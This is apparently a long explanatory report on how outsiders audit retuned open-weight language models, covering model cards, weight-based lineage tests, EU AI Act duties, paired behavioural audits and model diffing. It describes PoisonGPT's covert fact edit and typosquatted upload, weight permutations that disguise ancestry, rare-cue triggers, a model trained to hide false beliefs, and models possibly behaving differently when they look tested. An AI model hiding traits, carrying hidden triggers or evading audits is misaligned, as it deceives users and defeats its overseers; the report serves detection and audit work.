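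Hugging Face draws a family tree on the model's page from a field where the publisher names the starting model. The field is optional and nobody verifies it, as Bin Adil and Aamir point out in *modelDNA* (2026). They cite a finding that over 60 per cent of models on the hub document no parent, though some of these have none because their developers trained them from scratch.

A dataset's name helps most if the publisher has released the data. Anyone can read the answers that Nous Research used to train Arete. CWC lists only the kinds of source behind Enoch, so outsiders can't check how it chose the sources. A maker's complaints about other models often show the direction of a slant better than its description of its own model.

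Hugging Face keeps earlier versions of cards and files, so a reader can see whether a publisher deleted a warning or replaced the weights without changing the description. But a publisher can erase this history by deleting the repository and uploading it again.

The licence mainly covers what other people may do with the model, but it can also require some disclosure. Under Apache 2.0, the licence of Mistral NeMo, anyone who distributes a modified version must mark the files they changed, but they don't have to explain what the changes do. Some licence conditions also apply to a model's descendants, so *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) recommends tracing a model's full ancestry when checking compliance.

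Finally, the files include a chat template, a short script that turns a conversation into the single text the model reads. The template can insert a system prompt when the user supplies none. Two uploads with identical weights can therefore answer differently, and deleting a few lines removes a slant that comes from the template. CWC says that Enoch outperforms larger models "with default system prompts", so anyone repeating that test would need to know those prompts. GGUF, the format of the Enoch file, can store the template inside the model file, where ordinary software can display it.

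### Declared, reworded and blank cards

WokeAI declares Tankie's slant in plain political terms, so a reader knows what to expect. CWC and etemiz instead describe their work as promoting wellness, aligning AI with humanity and removing bias. Their cards are sincere and informative, but a reader has to infer that a model correcting "pro-pharma bias" may also give unusual answers about vaccines. Searching for the word "alignment" doesn't help find these models, because AI companies use it for their ordinary safety training. Technical language can be unclear too. CWC credits "very strong vector db alterations", but a vector database is a search index outside the model, so the phrase doesn't explain what changed in the weights.

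The model card that mii-llm published for propaganda-dpo-sx-v0.1 is blank, but its metadata names the starting model, Aurora-alpha-v0.1. The "dpo" in the model's name suggests that its dataset, propaganda_sx_mix, contains pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A "qwen2" tag shows that the model has the same design as Alibaba's Qwen 2, but not that it was derived from Qwen 2. The family tree lists two fine-tunes of Aurora. If the other one is a right-wing counterpart, the pair was probably an experiment.

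A model card with little detail is weak evidence of concealment, because large companies publish such cards too. The *Mistral NeMo* entry in the OSAI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, calls both of the model's official cards "severely limited". Mistral and its partner Nvidia disclose only that a large proportion of the training data was multilingual text and code. CWC discloses more about the data it added than Mistral does about the original training data.

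### How complete are model cards?

Popular models nearly always have a model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60 per cent of all models on the hub had none. Most slanted models have few downloads, so the hub-wide figure probably reflects them better.

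A manual review of model cards in *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found that nearly 68 per cent gave no information about the training data. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used software to extract information from the pages of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The software found a named dataset for 39 per cent, a licence for 73 per cent and technical limitations for 17 per cent.

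Some of their lower figures probably reflect the limits of the software more than the contents of the cards. The software found a meaningful description for only 0.22 per cent of models and a statement of intended use for none, whereas *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that about 60 per cent of 100 cards listed uses the model was not meant for. A program that reads labelled fields can miss what a publisher wrote in a paragraph. The CWC card, for example, names Mistral NeMo in a sentence, but its parent field seems to be blank, since the page shows no family tree.

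### Copies and merges

Someone who uploads a quantised copy writes a new card for it and may not repeat the original description. Some do this well, and many of the 269 best-documented models in Erfan and colleagues' study were GGUF copies. But conversion software labels the architecture in the Enoch file "llama", a label it uses for several models with a similar design, so a reader could mistake Enoch for a descendant of Meta's Llama.

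Model cards for merges lose information more easily because they have to describe several parents. If someone merged Red Rosie 12B, which is part Tankie, with another model and described the result as a role-play model, a reader would have to trace its parents back two steps to discover the Marxist influence. A blank parent field at either step would prevent the reader from tracing it.

### PoisonGPT

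In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin, two employees of Mithril Security, showed that a false name could hide an edited model. *PoisonGPT* describes how they downloaded GPT-J, a model from the research group EleutherAI, and used ROME to edit one fact, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to an account called EleuterAI, without the "h", because only EleutherAI's administrators can upload models to the real account.

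A news report in the AI Incident Database adds that the fake page told readers it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. The page didn't mention the altered fact, so a careful reader could have noticed the impersonation but not the edit.

Huynh and Hardouin argued that standard tests would also miss the edit, because the original and altered models differed by only 0.1 per cent in accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark. ToxiGen is about hateful language, so it was unlikely to detect a changed fact about the history of spaceflight. Their broader point still holds, because no general benchmark covers every fact. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the pair announced the edit.

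Hugging Face model pages now show each model's family tree, and the company has asked volunteers to fill in missing parent models by hand. Neither measure would stop a repeat of PoisonGPT, because an impostor could truthfully list GPT-J as the parent model.

### Testing ancestry from the weights

If the declared parent is missing or doubtful, an outsider can compare the model with candidate ancestors. Fine-tuning usually moves weights only slightly, whereas two models trained from different random starting points have unrelated weights even if their designs match. A common measure is the cosine between two lists of weights, a and b, taken from the same positions in each model:

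cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means the lists are proportional, and 0 means they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, samples about half a million numbers from each type of matrix, so it reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

The tool combines this measure with three others. In a test on 13 models with well-documented parents, it picked the right parent from eight candidates every time, and it made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. Bin Adil and Aamir interpret this as "no errors at this scale", since the sample was small.

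They also report that the tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had stretched a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and gave no verdict on one type of 4-bit file. In other 4-bit files it can identify the parent but can't tell rounding from light fine-tuning. It labelled one fine-tune a quantised copy because the weights had moved so little. If Enoch's retraining was light, the test might confirm that the published file descends from Mistral NeMo without showing that anyone retrained it. Closeness to the parent is therefore a poor measure of how far a model's opinions have moved. Measuring that requires the methods in "What can be learned by comparing the model with the one it was made from?".

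A publisher could also disguise the weights. Many layers multiply by one matrix, W₁, and then by another, W₂. Reordering the units between them scrambles both matrices without changing the model's output, and makes a number-by-number comparison fail. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, get round this by comparing products. If P is the reordering, the disguised matrices are PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ, and their product is the same as before:

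(W₂Pᵀ)(PW₁) = W₂W₁

Even independently trained models share part of this product, a multiple of the identity matrix, so Thakur and Khoury subtract that part and compare the rest. Their method correctly separated three relatives of Llama 2 from seven unrelated models with the same design. It works only on models with the same number of layers and width, and it can't tell which model was derived from the other.

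Training data can help show which model descends from which. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* relies on the expectation that a model assigns a higher probability to text after training on it, and that a child model inherits this increase. If an unknown model descends from Tankie, for instance, it should assign a higher probability to WokeAI's training data than Tankie's starting model does.

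Comparing weights cannot show that one model learned from another's answers. An auditor who compared weights could correctly trace Arete to Qwen but still miss that its slant came from Inkling, the model that supplied its new political answers.

### Reading a merge recipe

Merges are harder to trace, but if the auditor has a list of possible parents, the weights can reveal the proportions. Let y be the merged model's sampled weights, x₀ those of the shared starting model and x₁, x₂ and so on those of the possible parents. The tool looks for the shares β that best fit:

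y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

Subtracting x₀ matters because the parents are nearly identical and differ only in their fine-tuning changes. The maker of Monarch-7B published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for its parents, and modelDNA recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Even so, modelDNA did not certify the model as a merge, because two parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise.

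The list of candidates has to include the true parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir replaced a model's parent with its grandparents in the list, the tool assigned one of them a share of 0.44. An auditor who didn't know about Tankie could get a similarly misleading recipe for Red Rosie.

### Testing ancestry from the answers

Someone using a chatbot on a website can't see its weights but can compare its answers with those of a known model, as Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) do in *Stemma*. They look for multiple-choice questions that the known model gets wrong in a consistent, confident and unusual way, then put the same questions to the suspect model. Shared mistakes are good evidence of descent, as they are when scholars trace which manuscript a scribe copied. On 40 such questions, the chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer as its pretrained-only parent 39 times. A smaller Qwen3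 model, which they treated as unrelated, matched that parent's answer 10 times.

Across 770 pairs of models, the method detected 87.8 per cent of related pairs while wrongly matching 1 per cent of unrelated ones. At that error rate, testing an anonymous chatbot against 40 unrelated models would produce at least one false match about a third of the time, if the errors were independent. The method assumes that the chatbot's operator isn't trying to evade it.

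False matches can damage reputations. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics of a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei denied copying. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7.

### What hashes and signatures prove

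A hash is a short code calculated from every bit of a file. If a downloaded copy of Enoch has the same hash as CWC's file, the two files are practically certain to be identical. Changing one weight gives a completely different hash, so hashes can't show that two different files are related. A digital signature also shows that the holder of a particular key approved the file. Neither shows that the card describes the training accurately or that the model's health advice is sound. A signed file from "EleuterAI" would have passed a signature check, because the signature would have matched the impostor's own key.

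Newer tools sign a record of the training itself. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which records the datasets and computing environment as training runs, and AICert, which uses security hardware to tie a model to its data. Mithril Security announced AICert in its article on PoisonGPT. Such a record could show that CWC used the data it lists, but not that the data is true, so WokeAI could get a valid certificate for Tankie. The tools can't certify models that already exist. Retraining a model to check its history doesn't work well either, because random variation in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights.

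### What must someone who modifies a model disclose?

The European Union's AI Act places documentation duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the modifier can't know or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that pose a systemic risk.

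A common estimate of training compute is 6 × weights × tokens. For Arete, leaving out the cost of generating the answers, that gives:

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (52.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

The lower fallback threshold, about 3.3 × 10²², is roughly 3,900 times as high. Even Enoch probably falls short of it. If CWC's 100 million pages averaged 500 tokens each and CWC trained on them once, the total compute would be about 3.6 × 10²¹, a ninth of the threshold. The European Commission (2025) acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify and says its approach may change.

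The threshold suits the Commission's purpose of identifying modifications that make a model substantially more capable or dangerous. It is a poor guide to ideological change, since Arete's political answers changed sharply while its general abilities hardly changed. The threshold is only indicative, and the Commission will assess significant changes case by case, according to the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge. But a new worldview doesn't obviously count as a change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

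A modifier who crossed the threshold would have to document only the modification, including any new training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, publishers of free, open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For CWC, that would mean summarising its 100 million pages. The rules can apply to publishers outside the EU. Uploading a model to a hub can count as placing it on the market, but only in the course of a commercial activity, so the rules probably wouldn't cover many hobbyists.

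The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

It remains unclear who is responsible for a small modification. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick interprets the guidelines as implying that the original provider stays responsible, even though it may know nothing about the change. Orrick sees an exception if the modifier markets the model under its own name, as Nous Research does with Arete. But according to the Commission's FAQ, modifiers become providers only above the one-third threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, and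 only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

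## What can be learned by questioning the model?

Comparing weights can confirm that Enoch is derived from Mistral NeMo, but it can't show how Enoch answers questions about vaccines. To find that out, an outsider has to ask both models the same questions.

A paired audit gives the same prompts to a suspect model and the model it was tuned from, then measures how their answers differ. Outsiders can use it on any two models they can run. Because it compares the models with each other, auditors don't have to decide first where the political centre lies.

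### Setting up the comparison

The auditor needs the suspect model, its starting model and a control fine-tune. All three should run under the same conditions, including the system prompt, chat template, sampling settings and weight precision. If the suspect model exists only as a 4-bit file, as Enoch does, the auditor should run 4-bit copies of the other two.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows why the control matters. Kaplan fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Training on correct advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's by 31 points with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Without these controls, an auditor might have blamed the harmful advice for the whole loss of refusals.

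Kaplan also asked every model each question twice. On one set of questions, a model's two rounds of answers typically differed by about 3 points, so a gap of that size between two models means little.

An outsider can rarely build an ideal control, which for Enoch would require 100 million pages of ordinary text on similar subjects and the computing power to train on them. An easier substitute is an existing fine-tune of Mistral NeMo made for an unrelated purpose, though its training will differ from Enoch's in other ways besides its slant.

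### Choosing the questions

An audit of a health model should include claims that the evidence has settled, both true and false. It needs the true ones because fine-tuning may only have made the model more agreeable, in which case it will endorse more of both. The audit should also cover contested questions of value, such as whether schools should turn away unvaccinated children, and subjects far from health, because a slant can spread to them.

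The auditor should report each subject separately. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour and found clear shifts in two, but the overall score did not change.

Auditors who pick questions by hand tend to pick the ones that interest them. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem in their parliamentary test by including every motion voted on in a given period. Someone auditing a health model could use every entry in a published list of fact-checks, although the people who compiled the list also chose what to include.

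Each question needs several wordings, but these don't count as independent questions because answers to paraphrases tend to agree. In Kaplan's data, this agreement increased the variance of a comparison up to threefold. Asking 200 questions once each therefore gives more information than asking 50 questions in four wordings each.

The language of the questions also affects the answers. When Gurgurov and colleagues gave seven models a political questionnaire in 14 languages, every model's scores differed significantly between languages. Llama 3.1 8B also gave more than 50 times as many unusable answers in Russian as in English. But a question in Turkish may make a model answer as if for Turkey. Debevc and colleagues recommend comparing several countries that share a language to separate the effect of language from that of country.

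### Collecting and scoring the answers

Answers to forced-choice questions are easy to count, but they can miss a change in framing. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models may both answer "no" but hedge or justify it differently. Free-form answers show this difference and are closer to ordinary use.

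Token probabilities can reveal a shift too small to change the answer. If the probability of "true" rises from 0.03 to 0.30, the model will still usually answer "false". But *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the probabilities of the first token often don't match what a chat-trained model goes on to write, especially on sensitive topics where it may refuse. An auditor should therefore examine both token probabilities and written answers.

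Few auditors can read thousands of free answers, so most use another language model as a judge. How well judges agree with people depends on the task:

- Kaplan's judge agreed with the reviewers on 96 per cent of sampled replies that took a clear position.
- In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average of three judges' ratings of political lean had a correlation of only 0.626 with human ratings. That means the judges captured about 39 per cent of the variation in the human scores, on replies chosen because the judges disagreed about them most.
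- *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports agreement above 85 per cent in most languages, but notably less in Igbo.

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases largely cancel out when it scores both models, unless the change is one the judge can't detect. This is a real risk with ideology, because a judge that treats a slanted framing as normal will miss a shift towards it. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two encyclopedias, found that the choice of judge materially affected the results, and recommends a diverse panel of judges. The auditor should also hide which model wrote each answer and have people grade a sample of answers in every language and subject.

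### A worked example

Suppose an auditor asks about 200 health claims that the evidence has shown to be false. The starting model endorses 6 of them and the suspect endorses 58. These invented results break down as follows:

| | Suspect endorses | Suspect rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model endorses | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Starting model rejects | 54 | 140 | 194 |
| Total | 58 | 142 | 200 |

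Fifty-four answers moved towards endorsement and two moved away, so the difference is (54 − 2)/200 = 26 percentage points. If b answers moved one way and c the other, out of n, the standard error is:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(56 − 52²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.0326

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of error of about 6.4 points. The true difference on claims like these is probably between 20 and 32 points, far from zero.

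*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this question-by-question, or paired, comparison over a comparison of totals. The choice makes little difference here, since treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would give a margin of 6.7, but it matters much more when the models mostly agree. Suppose they endorsed 50 and 60 claims, with 12 answers moving towards endorsement and 2 away. The difference would be 5 points, with a margin of 3.6 if paired and 8.7 if not, so the change would be detectable only with pairing. Averaging several answers to each question further reduces the margin. In an example in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), it cuts the standard error of a paired comparison from 4 points to between 1 and 2.

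Suppose a control fine-tune endorses 9 of the 200 claims, 3 more than the starting model. That rise of 1.5 percentage points is roughly what fine-tuning alone might cause. The suspect endorses 58, which puts it (58 − 9)/200 = 24.5 points above the control, so nearly all of its shift comes from what it was taught. If the control had endorsed 45, fine-tuning alone might account for all but 6.5 points of the suspect's shift.

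The margin holds only if the 200 claims are separate. If they were really 50 claims in four wordings each, and this tripled the variance as in Kaplan's worst case, the margin would grow to about 11 points. A 26-point shift would still exceed that margin, but an 8-point one would not.

### How often is an alarm right?

The auditor in this example already had a suspect. Screening a whole hub is harder, because most models on it are not retuned. Suppose that 1 per cent are, and that a test detects 90 per cent of those but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 models:

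- 100 are retuned, and the test flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are not, and the test flags 495 of them.

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, or about 15 per cent. Applying a second test with the same error rates to the flagged models would raise that to about 77 per cent, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's, so repeating the same questions would not be enough. Other evidence can also make an alarm more reliable. If a complaint about "pro-pharma bias" in a model card leads the auditor to start from a 30 per cent chance that the model is retuned, an alarm from the first test is right about 89 per cent of the time.

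The same problem arises within a single audit. An auditor who tests 40 subjects at the usual 5 per cent significance level should expect two false alarms even if nothing has changed.

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI systems to search automatically for patterns in other models' behaviour. With existing search methods, between 40 and 95 per cent of the reported patterns were false. The researchers then used half the queries to find candidate patterns and the other half to test them on fresh answers, with a standard of evidence that became stricter as the number of candidates grew. This reduced the false share to about their 10 per cent target, but the searches found 36 per cent fewer real patterns on average. They also distinguish a pattern from an example, so a screenshot of one shocking answer doesn't show that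 a model usually answers that way.

### Ten wartime narratives in three languages

In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with three fine-tunes of it: Lapa, adapted for Ukrainian; Saiga, adapted for Russian; and MamayLM, a model for Ukraine from the Bulgarian institute INSAIT. The researchers asked all four models, in English, Ukrainian and Russian, about ten narratives that Russia has used to justify its war against Ukraine, such as that Ukrainians and Russians are one people or that Ukraine has a Nazi regime. Each model had to divide 100 per cent between the internationally recognised position and the Russian narrative.

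They expected the Ukrainian model to resist these narratives and the Russian one to accept them. The results were the reverse. These are the average probabilities given to the recognised position when the questions were in Russian and asked for a ranked list of arguments first:

| Model | Recognised position |
|---|---|
| Saiga (Russian) | 78% |
| MamayLM (Ukrainian, from Bulgaria) | 77.5% |
| Gemma 3 (starting model) | 70% |
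| Lapa (Ukrainian) | 50.5% |

Lapa favoured the Russian narrative on six of the ten questions. The gap between Saiga and Lapa was 15 points in English, 19 in Ukrainian and 27.5 in Russian, so an auditor who asked only in English would have found little more than half the gap that appeared in Russian.

Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Saiga's training data included Russian-language journalism and scholarship that rebuts these narratives, and that Lapa's contained little political argument. They also think that Lapa, when questioned in Russian, may fall back on what Gemma learned from Russian text. They did not examine the training data, and the last suggestion fits their results badly. A model that fell back on Gemma should score about 70, as Gemma did, rather than 50, so something in Lapa's fine-tuning probably changed its score.

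The written answers help explain the largest gap, which was on the "Nazi regime" question in Russian. Saiga gave the recognised position 95 per cent and Lapa gave it 30. Both listed similar facts, including the far right's poor election results, but Saiga labelled the opposing claims propaganda, while Lapa treated them as arguments of equal standing. A test of factual knowledge could have missed this difference.

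The requested format also affected the answer. When asked in Russian for ranked arguments about whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma wrote that the evidence that they are was "significantly stronger" but gave that view only 35 per cent. When asked for a quick summary instead, it gave 75 per cent. An auditor who recorded only the numbers would have missed the contradiction between the first answer's wording and its percentage.

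The study shows that a model's name and intended community are poor guides to its answers, but it can't establish how far these differences extend, because it used ten questions, without paraphrases, and had no control fine-tune. The researchers ran each prompt five times and got the same percentages, but they had switched off random sampling, so the repeats don't show whether another wording would give the same result. The models didn't diverge on everything. All four gave 75 per cent to the recognised position on Crimea in Russian, and Lapa never gave it less than 60 on the killings in Bucha. Kamińska and Klynina attribute this to the amount of legal and forensic documentation in the training data.

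### Why political tests are unstable

The Political Compass Test offers four answers to each proposition, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) argues that the test can give unstable and unreliable results when researchers use it on language models.

One study found that 10 of 12 earlier studies using the Political Compass Test had forced models to pick one of its four answers. When the researchers removed that instruction, some models never picked one, and even the most compliant model didn't for about a quarter of the propositions. Small changes in wording also moved the scores. GPT-3.5 scored further left and more libertarian when asked to "state your opinion" than when asked how it "perceives" a proposition. Those two results were further apart than the test's own placements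 of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

The team then had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear position on each proposition. On about a third of the propositions, a model that had mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version now mostly disagreed. No proposition changed the other way, which suggests the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement.

These models are old, and some newer ones answer more consistently. Gurgurov and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompt had little effect on the Aya Expanse models' answers within a single language, though differences between languages remained large.

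The model's guess about who is asking also affects the result. Törnberg and Schimmel found that answers moved right when the asker was a conservative Republican. They also asked the models who would normally ask them such questions, and 94 per cent of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer that person wanted, the models chose the one more typical of Democrats 75 per cent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that a model's account of what an asker wants may not reflect what determines its answer. Still, introducing the asker as a university researcher barely changed the answers, which fits the idea that the models already assumed a researcher was asking.

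Pairing removes some of these problems, because both models receive the same wording from the same apparent asker. It doesn't help if fine-tuning has changed how readily a model agrees with a statement or how much it adapts to the user. An auditor can check for both by reversing some statements and repeating the test with askers of different politics.

### Measuring symmetry and range

Newer tests avoid assigning a model a single political position. Phan and colleagues give a model matching requests from opposite sides, such as to criticise socialism and then capitalism. Sentiment Consistency measures how similarly the two answers are framed, and Helpfulness Consistency measures whether the model answers directly and with substance. A model that hedges every answer can score well on Sentiment Consistency and badly on Helpfulness Consistency, while a model that adopts whatever position the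 user requests can show the reverse pattern. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0 per cent on Sentiment Consistency and 76.3 per cent on Helpfulness Consistency.

This suits retuned models well, since a Marxist model would probably criticise capitalism more willingly than socialism. But the scores don't show which side a model favours. Helpfulness Consistency is also an average over all answers, so a model that helps one side fully and the other only partly can score the same as one that treats both alike. An auditor should report the average for each side separately.

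Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, measured the range of views a model will express. They had each model write essays on the Political Compass propositions, first with no assigned role and then in eight extreme roles, such as a right-wing authoritarian. A judging model rated how far each essay agreed with the proposition, and these ratings matched the researchers' own on 90.3 per cent of a sample. The researchers then calculated how much of the political map each model covered. GPT-4 and DeepSeek V2 were both near the centre by default, but GPT-4 covered 45 per cent of the map and DeepSeek V2 covered less than 6 per cent.

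Retuning could stop a model from arguing the other side without changing its default position, and this test would detect that. A narrow range can also mean that the model is bad at playing roles, so the comparison with the starting model is still necessary.

### The AHA leaderboard

All these scores depend on a reference, which is unusually clear in *AHA Leaderboard* (2025). The leaderboard's author, who is also involved in making Ostrich, chose several models as "ground truth" and ranks others on AHA ("AI–human alignment") by how often they agree with those models. These include Satoshi 7B, Mike Adams's earlier Neo models, a model trained only on posts from Nostr, and one fine-tuned by the author and friends.

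The method resembles an ordinary benchmark. Each model answers about 1,000 questions, most of them controversial and worded so that the answer starts with yes or no. Two judging models check whether the answers match the reference. The system prompt describes the model as "a brave bot and not afraid of telling the truth", which might encourage unconventional answers. Uncontroversial questions are gradually being removed, which widens the gaps between models.

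The author admits that the ranking is somewhat subjective and invites others to contribute models. That openness is useful, but a high score still means only that a model's answers agree with those of Adams, Satoshi 7B and the author's circle. Suppose the reference models contradict a medical textbook on every one of 100 yes-or-no health questions. The same answers that score 70 per cent on the leaderboard would then score 30 per cent against the textbook.

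The textbook is a reference too, as were the source documents behind Nous's Propaganda_Eval. Clinical trials can show whether the textbook or Adams's models are right about a herb, but they can't settle questions of values. The leaderboard could still be useful in a paired audit. If a suspect model's answers match those of Adams's models much more closely than its starting model's answers do, the auditor learns which way the suspect moved without having to decide which answers are true.

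### What questioning misses

An audit can't detect a slant on a subject that nobody asked about. Pope and colleagues try to solve this by comparing two models over a broad set of prompts. One language model reads pairs of answers and proposes a difference, and another tests that proposal on new answers without knowing which of the two compared models wrote them. To check the method, the team used hidden instructions to give a model 36 personas, one at a time. The method identified the persona in every run from prompts on other subjects, and on average 65 per cent of those subjects revealed it. But the instruction was active in every conversation, which makes a persona much easier to find than a slant confined to one subject, such as the LeagueCoin promotion.

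Broad comparison can also find a real change but miss the important one. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a test on a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. The two methods tested both missed this assumption. They reported instead that the answers had become shorter and worse, which was true but only a side effect of the fine-tuning.

Behaviour tied to a rare cue is even harder to find. If a model changes its answers only when a prompt contains a certain name, and that name appears in one prompt in 10,000, an audit of 1,000 random prompts has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. If a model shows no slant on 300 random prompts, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that slant would appear in fewer than about 1 per cent of answers to similar prompts. That result doesn't cover other kinds of prompt. Röttger and colleagues note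 that no finite set of answers can guarantee how a model will behave.

The cue can be an ordinary setting, such as whether the model reasons before answering, rather than a secret phrase. In Kaplan's experiment, a Qwen model trained on data that was three-quarters harmful advice was almost indistinguishable from the control when it reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often on questions about seeking extra resources or power for itself. About 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the difference. Many operators turn reasoning off to save money, so an auditor should test a model both ways.

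The audit itself may also be a cue. Two judging models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. The most test-like questions showed no less change than the others, which suggests that the models weren't hiding the change, but Kaplan could not rule out that they were. An auditor can reduce this risk by putting some questions inside ordinary tasks, such as asking for a week's meal plan for someone with diabetes and checking whether the plan includes stopping insulin.

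## What can be learned by comparing the model with the one it was made from?

An auditor who asks Enoch and Mistral NeMo about vaccines will learn how their answers on vaccines differ, but will miss a slant on any subject left out of the questions. Model diffing compares what the two models compute on ordinary text, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the subject. Fine-tuning often leaves small traces there of what the model learned, and several methods turn those traces into a list of words that hint at the training data.

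Methods for comparing the two models need different levels of access. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* concentrates on methods that need only the models' written answers, which also work on closed models. Other methods use the logits, activations or weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model and the model it was made from can use all of these methods.

### Which words become more likely?

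Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare logits. They give both models the same piece of web text, x, and subtract one model's logit for each token v from the other's:

Δᵥ(x) = ℓᵥ(x, fine-tuned model) − ℓᵥ(x, starting model)

A positive value means fine-tuning raised the token's score. They recommend computing this value at each of the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 contexts.

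A single difference reveals little, so the method combines differences across contexts. The simpler way to do this, Top-K aggregation, picks the K tokens whose logits rose most in each context, with K usually 100, and then ranks tokens by the number of contexts in which they were picked.

This invented example uses three contexts and sets K to 2. The suspect model was retuned on alternative health, and the columns show the change in each token's logit.

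| Token | "The match ended in a" | "She parked near the" | "Rain will reach the" | Times in top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxins | +0.9 | +0.6 | +0.8 | 3 |
| herbal | +0.7 | +0.3 | +0.7 | 2 |
| church | +0.1 | +0.5 | 0.0 | 1 |
| draw | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| coast | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.4 | 0 |

"Toxins" and "herbal" rank first, although the texts are about football, parking and the weather. Neither model is likely to write "toxins" there. If the starting model gave the word a one-in-a-million chance after "She parked near the", a rise of 0.6 in its logit would make that about 1.8 in a million, a change that someone who read only the models' answers would not notice.

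If a maker trained a model on several subjects, this list will jumble them together. The second way of combining the differences, non-negative matrix factorisation, sorts the tokens into groups. The software builds a table M with a row for each context and a column for each token, keeps the largest rises and sets everything else to zero. It then looks for two smaller tables, also without negative numbers, whose product is close to M:

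M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each group appears in each context. For a model like Ostrich, this might separate words about fasting from words about Bitcoin. Kocher and colleagues tried it on a model trained on false claims about cake baking and code comments. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another mostly coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic training documents, so a group can reflect the format of the training data instead of its subject.

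### Finding hidden beliefs

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. One belief was that reward models score recipes higher for including chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. In a single pass, Diff Mining found words related to about a third of the 52 beliefs.

The signal was not very strong. "Chocolate" was among the 100 largest rises in 12.5 per cent of contexts, but common words such as "for" and "in" were also among them in nearly 8 per cent. An auditor who saw "chocolate" would still have had to work out the model's belief about it. The top token, "AI", appeared in about 60 per cent of contexts and pointed to the theme that all 52 beliefs shared.

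The results also depend on the text used for the comparison. When the researchers used multilingual text instead of English web pages, words for colours ranked highest, matching a belief about answers written in Spanish. An auditor looking for the Chinese government's line should therefore run the comparison on Chinese text as well as English.

Traits that a model displays openly may be easier to find than concealed ones. For a model trained to have a maths-loving personality, the top token was a word for mathematics, which appeared in 85 per cent of contexts. Enoch and Tankie also express their views openly, so those views may be more like this trait than like the 52 concealed beliefs.

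### Differences in activations

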